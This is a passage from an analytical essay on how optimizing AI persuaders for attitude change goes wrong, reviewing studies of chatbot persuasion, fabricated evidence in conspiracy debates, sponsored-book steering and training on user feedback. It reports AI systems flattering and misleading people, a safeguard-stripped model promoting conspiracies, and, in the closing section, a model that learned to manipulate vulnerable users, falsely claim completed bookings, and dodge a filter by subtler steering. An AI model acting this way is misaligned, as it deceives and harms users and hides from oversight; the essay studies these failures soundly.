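The number of claims accounts for most of the gain in the last row but very little in the other two, so the reward model must mainly have selected for something else, perhaps more relevant claims or clearer explanations. It may also have selected replies with more bias leverage. Nobody measured that, but it could account for some of the roughly 2 unexplained points. If the slope is right, those points are also a rough upper limit on how much bias this kind of selection could have added.

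The reward model increased persuasion much less with the commercial models, and not at all in the second experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, leaving the reward model less to choose from. This follows the regressional rule, because selection can only favour what varies. Training models to imitate some 9,000 highly persuasive conversations did not help significantly either. A model fine-tuned on successful Reddit comments had also disappointed the Zurich researchers.

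### What the extra claims cost in accuracy

A second model with access to web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings also matched the professionals' fairly closely. It put 81% of all claims on the accurate side of the scale. The share was lower where persuasion was higher. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% with the information prompt. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

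Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, training and prompt was predicted to be the most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The overall average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

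A person in one of these conversations saw about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 for the average participant. Accurate claims more than tripled, which counts against the idea that the persuasive chatbots replaced information with lies. But about a third of the extra claims were inaccurate, twice the usual share.

The loss of accuracy may not be caused by intervening. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests checking whether a failure disappears when the chooser only selects, and here it doesn't. Among the Llama models, selecting replies with the reward model added 1.15 claims and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the information prompt added at least 15 claims and lowered that share by 16 points. Per added claim, selection lowered accuracy at least as much as instruction did, though the models differ and the ratio may not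 hold elsewhere.

### Do false claims persuade better?

One explanation is that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, so selecting for persuasion selects for falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one Llama model to use fabricated information. The model changed people's attitudes by 0.7 points less than it did with the ordinary information prompt, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

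The test was weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. At ten claims per conversation, that is one more false claim in every four conversations. Even if a false claim changed attitudes by a whole point more than a true one, the average change would have risen by only a quarter of a point, too little to notice.

The comparison across all conditions is better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims did not persuade significantly more. In the experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

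False claims therefore seem to work about as well as true ones. A chooser who looks only at attitude change has no reason to prefer or avoid them, but they are often easier to come by. In the Old Bailey games, by contrast, false information was among the strategies associated with the largest belief shifts. An invented confession is far stronger than anything in the real evidence. On a question like housing policy, an inaccurate claim may often be a somewhat wrong percentage, which is hardly more convincing than the right one.

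### Do the accurate facts run out?

*How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests another explanation. Models that add more and more information may eventually run out of facts they can state reliably and turn to weaker material. This is the extremal case, like the program that starts inventing items once it has used up its sound ones, and it fits the high share of inaccurate claims among the extra ones.

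The idea that the models ran out of true things to say fits some other results less well. More than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released over two years earlier. In the later experiments with human persuaders, chatbots made about 37 claims per conversation, and some of the models were still more accurate on average than the humans. There are evidently more than 22 true claims to make about a policy in British politics. If there was a limit, it was probably a particular model's knowledge or how carefully the model used it.

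A fairer test would compare early and late claims by the same model in the same conversation. If accurate facts run out, accuracy should fall as the conversation goes on, and fall soonest on obscure topics. If the information prompt instead lowers accuracy even when accurate facts are available, the model's first message should already be less accurate than it would be without the prompt.

### Counting arguments

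Neither explanation accounts for why more claims persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities that their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect. More claims may also make it likelier that a person meets one that appeals to them. If each claim has a 5% chance of appealing, six claims give a 26% chance that at least one does, and 22 give a 68% chance. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

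Psychologists have long studied the last possibility. In *The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave people a text in favour of a new graduation exam. Some believed the exam would start the next year and others that it would start in ten years, so only the first group had much reason to care. The researchers varied how many arguments the text contained and whether they were strong or weak, based on a pre-test.

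In the 1984 experiment, people with little at stake responded to the number of arguments rather than their quality. For people with a lot at stake, adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive, and adding weak ones made it less persuasive. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, explain the first pattern by a rule of thumb that longer messages are more convincing, and note that people often notice differences in quality only when they examine the content carefully. The 1984 experiment compared three arguments with nine, a smaller range than the chatbots covered.

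It isn't clear which group the chatbots' partners resemble. They kept talking for longer than they had to, so they were probably interested, but even interested people need time to check claims. The unconstrained chatbots in the experiments with human persuaders sent almost 300 words at a time, within a second of the person's message, and few people can check about 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation.

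When the researchers held the chatbot to the speed and message length of championship debaters, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving it level with debaters who had had extra coaching. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation. So the extra claims apparently persuaded people by raising perceived support, as in the diagram. But perceived support can rise with or without a rise in actual support, and people's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

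Two findings are evidence against the idea that people simply count claims. Attitudes that rest on a superficial cue tend to fade faster than those that rest on careful thought, so if people were only counting, the chatbots' effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. They didn't, although by then both effects were so small that the comparison is weak. Costello and colleagues also told their chatbot, which argued against conspiracy theories, to keep its replies short, and it made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.30 points per claim, this should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the estimated effect rose by 2.7 points, with an interval that allows for a drop of at most about 1.5. Conspiracy theories are an unusual topic, though, because the chatbot was answering the particular evidence that each person had cited, and there a few good answers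 may persuade more than many facts.

If people do count claims, the information prompt is a clear case of causal Goodhart. Counting is normally reasonable, but a prompt that asks for more claims raises the number whichever side the chatbot argues for, so perceived support rises for either side, including the one with the poorer case. This would also be bias exploitation, even if every claim were true, because the department or the developer would be using the person's own rule of thumb against them.

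### Stafford's case for evidence

Some readers were much more optimistic. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, calls the results good news for human rationality. On this reading, language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and backing up a claim with facts matters more than the tricks psychologists have recommended. Tailoring messages to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

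The conspiracy experiments support this. When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points instead of 10.9. That chatbot used many more stories and metaphors, but these did not make up for the missing facts. When the chatbot was told to inform people and not to persuade them, belief fell about as much as with the standard version.

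Stafford seems largely right about the people in these experiments. Someone who hears a relevant figure from a source they have no reason to distrust, and changes their mind somewhat, is not being irrational. But the reasons they got were not necessarily good, because around 40% of some models' claims were inaccurate under the information prompt, and people could hardly tell which. Stafford acknowledges this, and compares the models' indifference to truth with the philosophical definition of bullshit. He expects people to stop trusting models that prove unreliable. That may happen, but only if people discover the inaccuracies, and the participants mostly didn't.

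The ranking of the prompts is also weaker evidence against psychological tricks than it seems. Deep canvassing is mostly listening, and moral reframing appeals to values the person holds, so neither relies on a known error in reasoning. The prompts for stories and social norms come closer, but no prompt told a model to describe a risk as "90% survive" or to present one study as if it were ten. A chatbot following the information prompt can do both, and the researchers would have counted the result as information.

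Leaving out the facts altogether has a similar drawback as a test. It removes both the support for a conclusion and the appearance of support, so we would expect a smaller effect whether people judge how good the claims are or just respond to how many there are.

### Telling weighing from counting

An experiment could settle this by changing the number of claims without changing the evidence. Suppose the health department writes five versions of a leaflet, all equally long and equally easy to read:

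| Content | If readers weigh the claims | If readers count the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent true findings | Baseline | Baseline |
| The same three findings, split into twelve claims | No change | Larger effect |
| The three findings and nine true but irrelevant claims | No change or smaller effect | Larger effect |
| Twelve independent true findings | Larger effect | Larger effect |
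| The three findings and nine invented ones | Larger effect | Larger effect |

Comparing the second and third versions would show whether readers weigh the claims or count them. It would also show whether more claims persuade by giving readers more chances to find an argument they like, since splitting a finding into four adds no new argument. Comparing the last two versions would show whether false findings persuade better than true ones. That comparison would use nine invented claims, whereas the Llama model's instruction added only a fraction of one on average. Following Petty and Cacioppo, the department should run the test both on readers who have to decide about the vaccine this week and on readers who don't, because people might weigh the claims when they have to decide and count them when they don't.

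## Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The experiments with political chatbots can't show whether the side with better reasons persuades people more, because it is hard to say which side of a question about housing policy has better reasons. Conspiracy theories make a better test because most of them are false. Suppose a chatbot argues for a theory to some people and against it to others. If attitude change tracks good reasons, the attitudes of people who hear the case against the theory should change more.

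### Truth sensitivity

Someone may believe a false headline because they can't tell it from a true one, or because they believe most headlines. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* separates these two causes using signal detection theory. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* calls the ability to tell true from false *truth sensitivity*. In its first study, participants accepted 46% of the true items and 28% of the false ones.

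A measure can also be more or less truth-sensitive. For attitude change, this is

truth sensitivity = attitude change when arguing for the better-supported side − attitude change when arguing for the other side

A persuader can change people's attitudes a lot and still have a truth sensitivity of zero. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's more hopeful argument that logical debate, at least in ideal conditions, is a stronger weapon for the good side than for the bad one.

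Truth sensitivity matters most when the person choosing between messages hasn't settled on a conclusion. The health department has already decided to recommend the vaccine and only compares leaflets that do so. But a developer who rewards a chatbot for changing attitudes on thousands of topics, whichever side it takes, may reward it as much for defending false conclusions as true ones.

### The same model on both sides

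*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 then talked to a language model, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three experiments, the model's instructions explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

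The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a research organisation where several of the authors work, had retrained to drop its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference wasn't significant, and the data allow for an advantage to the debunking side of at most about 1 point. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o, which was just as willing to argue for conspiracy theories. The third told GPT-4o to be truthful, and the fourth used newer models:

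| Model | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | Truth sensitivity | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 88.6% |

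The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracy theories and argued against them instead. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points among the people it was told to convince.

These are before-and-after changes, since the experiments had no control group. Any general drift in people's answers would therefore make one side look more persuasive and the other less. In Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who only chatted about an unrelated topic. The same drift here would mean that the first model really raised belief by about 15.0 points and lowered it by about 10.7. But the people in *Just the Facts* were committed believers, whose second ratings had more room to fall than to rise, so the drift was probably smaller among people who started near the middle.

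### Large shifts, posts and corrections

The averages don't show how much the size of individual shifts varied. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguing for a theory convinced many people that it might be true, while arguing against it convinced fewer people but made them abandon it more completely. That would make sense if one decisive fact can disprove a theory, whereas suggestive evidence can only make it somewhat more likely.

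The scale may explain part of the difference, though. A belief can't rise by 40 points if it starts above 60, or fall by 40 if it starts below 40. The average starting belief was 55, so more people probably lacked room to rise than to fall. Counting large shifts may also stop favouring the truth once someone optimizes for them. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

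Debunking a conspiracy theory also changed what people would say in public much more than arguing for it did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When arguing for the theory, Claude and Grok increased favourable posts by a little under 9 points, which wasn't quite significant, and Gemini had no detectable effect. Even when Costello and colleagues counted only the conversations in which the model did as instructed, debunking changed posts about three times as much as arguing for the theory.

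The gap in willingness to post was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side, so posting must reflect something besides how convincing the arguments were. The gap therefore doesn't establish that willingness to post is a better proxy than attitude change. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing doubtful claims, perhaps because doing so can hurt their reputation. If so, posting favours true conclusions only when they are also respectable, and someone who has just heard good evidence of a real cover-up might also hesitate to post about it.

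The clearest difference appeared after a correction. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second model that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also got a correction, and the effect of debunking persisted. So attitude change was sensitive to truth only when measured after a correction.

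Exposing the false evidence undid the models' persuasion, but this doesn't show that the false evidence had persuaded people. Withdrawing the false claims alone should have returned belief to about its starting point. Belief fell below that point, so the second conversation must also have given people reasons against the theory or made them distrust anything in its favour. Some of the first conversation's effect may have survived too. After the correction, people were 5.8 points below their starting belief, compared with 12.1 points for those who had heard only debunking. In the second experiment, the figures were 3.2 and 12.9. These gaps could also be due to the correction having a narrower task than debunking.

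### Asking the audience

If attitude change doesn't track good reasons, the health department could instead choose messages by asking readers to rate them. In the first experiment, choosing by readers' ratings would have favoured the false side slightly more than choosing by attitude change. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory at 4.11 out of 5 on average and the arguments against it at 3.84. They also thought the model arguing for the theory had been more collaborative and had given them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They rated the two models as about equally unbiased.

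One plausible explanation, from Costello and colleagues, is that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against one challenged their judgement. A claim that contradicts the usual account may also seem more informative than one that repeats it. More generally, a rating of argument quality measures perceived support, which false evidence and many biases raise.

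The article's ratings are not entirely consistent. It reports that, across all four experiments combined, people rated the debunking models 0.23 standard deviations higher on a combination of the same questions. But the first two experiments clearly went the other way, so the last two would have to have favoured debunking by more than half a standard deviation. The reported direction may therefore be a misprint. Either way, the size of the gap did not depend on how many of a model's claims were false.

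Individual ratings are also noisy. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), people who compared pairs of debaters for persuasiveness agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188. The overall rankings were still stable, so a department could get a reliable average by asking enough readers, but that average would still favor a bad argument if most readers preferred it.

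### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing for conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking remained about as effective as before, at 11.0 points.

GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, which explains part of the reduction. In those conversations it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of its earlier effect. So of the 7.3 points that the instruction removed, roughly 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from the model not promoting the theory.

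The 4 points, about a third of the original effect, are a rough estimate of how much of it depended on false claims. The estimate could be too high, because the instruction may also have made GPT-4o more hesitant about true claims. It could be too low, because 5.9% of the claims were still false, and because GPT-4o probably changed sides most often when there was little true to say for the theory, which would leave the conversations about more defensible theories.

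The other 7.6 points may have causes other than bias exploitation. A theory that someone is unsure about may have a few real facts in its favour, and a person who hears them for the first time should find it slightly more plausible. GPT-4o could also select suggestive facts and leave out the context, which researchers call *paltering*. That misleads people in the same way as hiding that a leaflet's ten findings come from one small trial. Bias exploitation in the narrower sense, such as getting people to count claims without weighing them, could account for some of the remainder or none of it. Nobody labelled the conversations for it, so these experiments show only that it accounts for at most about two-thirds of the original effect.

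Other comparisons suggest that false claims weren't essential. In the most accurate quarter of conversations, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. In the fourth experiment, Claude lied much less than Grok or Gemini and raised belief the most. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the truth instruction, because the accurate conversations may have been about more plausible theories, and the newer models differ in many ways besides honesty.

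Banning false claims probably weakened the side arguing for conspiracy theories so much because it has fewer true claims to draw on. Someone arguing against a false theory has plenty of true things to say, and only 4.5% of GPT-4o's claims on that side were false even when it had permission to lie. The political experiments suggested that false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, so the truth sensitivity of 6.4 points seems to have come from limits on the persuader, with readers doing little to penalise falsehood. A chooser who optimizes for attitude change can't rely on those limits unless something else enforces them, such as the penalties that researchers imposed on the Old Bailey prosecutors.

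### Questions with known answers

With conspiracy theories, the false side is nearly always the conspiracy. Debunking might have produced more large shifts because it was true, or because the ordinary account of an event is familiar and easy to accept. Quiz questions avoid this problem because a researcher can randomly assign a persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people ten questions with two possible answers each, and paid them for getting answers right. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a human, whom the researchers paid for persuading, or with a language model. The first experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second used DeepSeek v3 with a partly different set of questions. From the published accuracy figures one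 can also work out what share of the answers each persuader changed:

| Persuader | Correct alone | Correct when persuader argued for right answer | Correct when persuader argued for wrong answer | Wrong answers put right | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

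In percentage points, misleading people worked at least as well as informing them. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1, and DeepSeek raised it by 8.3 and lowered it by 17.5. But most people already knew the answer, so far more answers could be made wrong than corrected. The last two columns adjust for this and show a clear advantage for truthful persuasion. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that the high starting accuracy may have hidden some of the benefit of truthful persuasion.

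The last two columns are a better guide to how people respond to arguments. But the raw points matter for Goodhart's law, because someone selecting for persuasiveness would normally measure those. A program rewarded for raw changes in people's answers, and free to choose its side, would score well by arguing against true things that most people already believe.

Quiz takers also became better at resisting the models. Their compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their compliance with its right answers did not fall significantly. A test that exposes people to a persuader only once may therefore be less sensitive to truth than a longer one.

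Liu and colleagues found one possible sign that Claude exploited people's biases. It used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than human persuaders did, and this difference statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its 7.6-point advantage over them. Confidence is often a fair sign of knowledge, but here Claude was arguing for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Some other feature of Claude's style that tends to accompany these words might also explain the result.

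### Who was unsure

The conspiracy experiments used uncertain participants, which may explain much of the near-tie between arguing for and against the theories. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for a right or wrong answer. The researchers pooled four experiments to estimate how much more often a language model succeeded when it argued for the right answer. The advantage was about 1 percentage point when people had been 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points when they had been 90% confident.

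On this scale, 0% means having no idea which answer is right. A belief of 75 out of 100 in a conspiracy theory is halfway between complete uncertainty and certainty, so it corresponds to about 50% confidence. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments was therefore in the range where Jones and colleagues would expect little or no truth sensitivity.

The truth's advantage came mainly from people who were confident and right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's success at talking people out of a right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while its success at correcting a wrong one fell only from 83% to 77%. People got 45% of the answers wrong when they were at least 90% confident, but confident people may still have had enough to say to expose a weak argument. The truth had no advantage when the adviser just named an answer without discussing it.

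Discussion alone didn't teach people which adviser to trust. In one experiment, nobody told people the correct answers, and an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of people on the last question, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. In an earlier experiment, people saw the correct answers. They rated the unreliable adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them. So asking people how reliable an adviser is can reveal doubts that attitude change misses, though these people had already seen the correct answers.

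Jones and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with success. After accounting for other tactics, they found that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high when the model flattered the person and about 1.6 times as high when it made misleading statements, although human raters often disagreed about what was misleading. They found no such association for outright false statements. Flattery has no bearing on whether a physics answer is right, so this is closer to bias exploitation than anything in the conspiracy experiments. The model may flatter people more when they are already changing their minds, but flattery in its first message also predicted success.

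Results for uncertain people may not carry over to people with settled views. Costello and colleagues found in *Just the Facts* that debunking also works on committed believers, whose average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 in their second experiment. There is no comparable result for confident sceptics who hear the case for a conspiracy theory, but the quiz results suggest that they would be harder to persuade. If so, attitude change would depend more on whether the claim is true among people with settled views than among uncertain people.

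Optimizing for attitude change could make persuasion depend less on good reasons. Researchers wrote the instructions for all of these persuaders, and nobody selected arguments or trained models by how far they moved participants. If flattery or confident wording raises scores, as the correlations tentatively suggest, it would do so whether the answer was right or wrong. Selecting for higher scores would then add more of it to arguments on both sides, even where the true side had been persuading people with good reasons.

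## Adversarial: persuaders with goals of their own

Selecting for attitude change can favour flattery even when nobody wants to mislead the reader. But many persuaders have goals other than informing the reader. Shops want sales and political campaigns want votes, and either may be willing to get them without giving good reasons.

The advertising firm that the health department dealt with also worked for a vaccine manufacturer, so it had goals of its own. A seller does too, and a shopper who takes a convincing pitch as a sign of a good product is using much the same proxy as the department.

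### Cobras and hidden searches

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases by where the persuader's motive comes from. In *adversarial misalignment*, the persuader already has its own goal, as the advertising firm did. They relate this to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In a *cobra effect*, the chooser creates the motive by rewarding the measure. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

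In both cases, the agent makes the proxy fail in ways familiar from the other three varieties. If the department pays a writer per point and the writer adds a frightening story to earn more, the result is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect. In a non-causal cobra effect, the writer only selects among drafts, which is harder for the department to notice. Suppose ten firms each write a thousand drafts, test them privately and submit their best one. The department thinks it is choosing among ten ordinary drafts, the best of which would score about 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the firms' private tests work like the department's, it is getting something close to the best of ten thousand drafts, which would score about 3.9 above. The department therefore faces all the risks of a strong search, even though it compared only ten drafts itself.

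It is less clear whether a model trained only on attitude change counts as an adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant write the rewarded agent's goal as its original goal plus the chooser's metric. A human writer's original goal might be a good reputation or little work. The model has at most the metric, so it is a limiting case of the cobra effect, in which the whole motive comes from the trainer. It doesn't fit adversarial misalignment, because it has no further goal that high scores would serve. The trained Old Bailey prosecutor didn't look much like a schemer either, since it often failed to recognise its own fabrications as false.

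For practical purposes, whether a persuader treats people differently matters more than whether it has goals. Every reader and inspector of a leaflet sees the same text, but a chatbot can give vulnerable people different answers or behave better when someone is checking. Researchers can test for both behaviors without deciding whether the model has goals.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

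El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played each person using a different biography. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning version. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

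GPT-4o then checked the messages for 1,024 new items per task against the source material. With training on comments, the results were:

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | False or misleading messages | Populist messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
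| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | – |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | – |

The largest relative change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57, even though the simulated readers liked its posts more. Some of the other changes could easily be due to chance. For instance, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, and its win rate hardly changed.

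The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from two Llama models with different training, and the one with the 6.3% sales gain had only a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic details. The models again became more popular, and misrepresentation and populism again increased. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which had risen with the original audience, fell slightly. So the side effects of training seem to depend on the audience.

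To test whether the gains carried over to people, human participants compared pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Outright misrepresentation can't explain much of this, because only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were misleading. Even if all of those pitches won comparisons that would otherwise have been even, they would add only 1.3 of the 6.2 points above 50%. The rest must come from other causes, such as clearer writing, harmless enthusiasm or bias leverage, which nobody measured.

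Populism is closer to bias exploitation than the false claims are. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained models had the candidate oppose "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". In the Gemini conversations about public policy, maligning others was also associated with more belief change. By contrast, some of the disinformation looks accidental. One trained model reported 80 deaths from a bombing when the article reported at least 78, a difference that seems unlikely to help any persuader.

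### Selling books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested persuaders with a commercial goal on 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States. Participants picked a book they expected to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot powered by one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

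| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Because sponsorship was random, it was unrelated to a book's quality or how well it suited the reader. An adviser who relied only on good reasons would have led people to sponsored books about 20% of the time. Comparing the second and third rows suggests that more than half of the people who chose a sponsored book in the third row would have chosen a different one if the chatbot hadn't tried to persuade them.

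People who reported bias named the books they thought were promoted, and detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored. People who reported no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot openly steered reported any bias. The warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy but reduced the share of sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues note that people may have seen the labels without connecting them with bias in the chatbot's advice. In that case, the 35.1% understates how many knew that someone was promoting certain books.

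The chatbots seldom invented facts about the books. They used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books in nearly every conversation, much more often than for other books. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. These associations don't establish what worked, because the models chose their tactics during the conversation. As with paltering, every sentence in such a conversation can be true and still leave a sensible shopper with a distorted comparison.

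People mostly stood by their choices. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, about as many people kept the book after persuasion as after an ordinary search. When they revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and 1.2 in the search condition. This suggests the persuasion did little harm, although the books came from lists of readers' favourites and a bad choice had minor consequences. The result might be different for a pension or a medical treatment.

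Hiding their intent made the chatbots much less persuasive. Sponsored choices fell by 20.5 percentage points, mainly because the chatbots wrote more even-handed descriptions and personalised their advice less. The warning and labels had reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, so a seller interested only in immediate sales would do better to promote the books openly. Hiding the intent makes sense if being discovered has other consequences, such as a fine or the loss of a customer.

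Disclosure may reduce a persuader's influence more in politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points on a 0–100 scale. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made practically no difference. A similar warning from Costello and colleagues made no clear difference, but their data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 6 points, so the two results may differ less than they seem to.

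### Singling out the people who can be manipulated

*Targeting* changes which tactics selection can favour. Suppose a frightening reply moves 2% of people 30 points towards vaccination but annoys everyone else, who move 5 points away. Its average effect is 0.6 − 4.9 = −4.3 points, so a department that sends the same text to everyone will drop it. A chatbot that can recognise the 2% and frighten only them raises the average by 0.6 points. A tactic must still raise the score to survive, but it now needs to work only on the people who receive it.

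A gain of 0.6 points would be too small for the department's usual test to detect. A group of two hundred readers would include about four of the vulnerable people, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of 2 points. Training on many thousands of conversations could still pick up the gain.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that ordinary training can produce this kind of targeting. They trained a small Llama model to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to give in. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist.

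Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible, as long as other cues distinguished them. After this training, the model scored about the same as before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A test with few of the cues that distinguish these users will rarely trigger the behaviour.

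Nobody gave the model a hidden goal or told it to avoid detection. In this setting, the tests missed the behaviour because it was rare. Something closer to active concealment appeared in another setting, where users asked the model to book tickets but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This filter removed the lies it could recognise but missed subtler steering, which still earned reward. The trained model therefore stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

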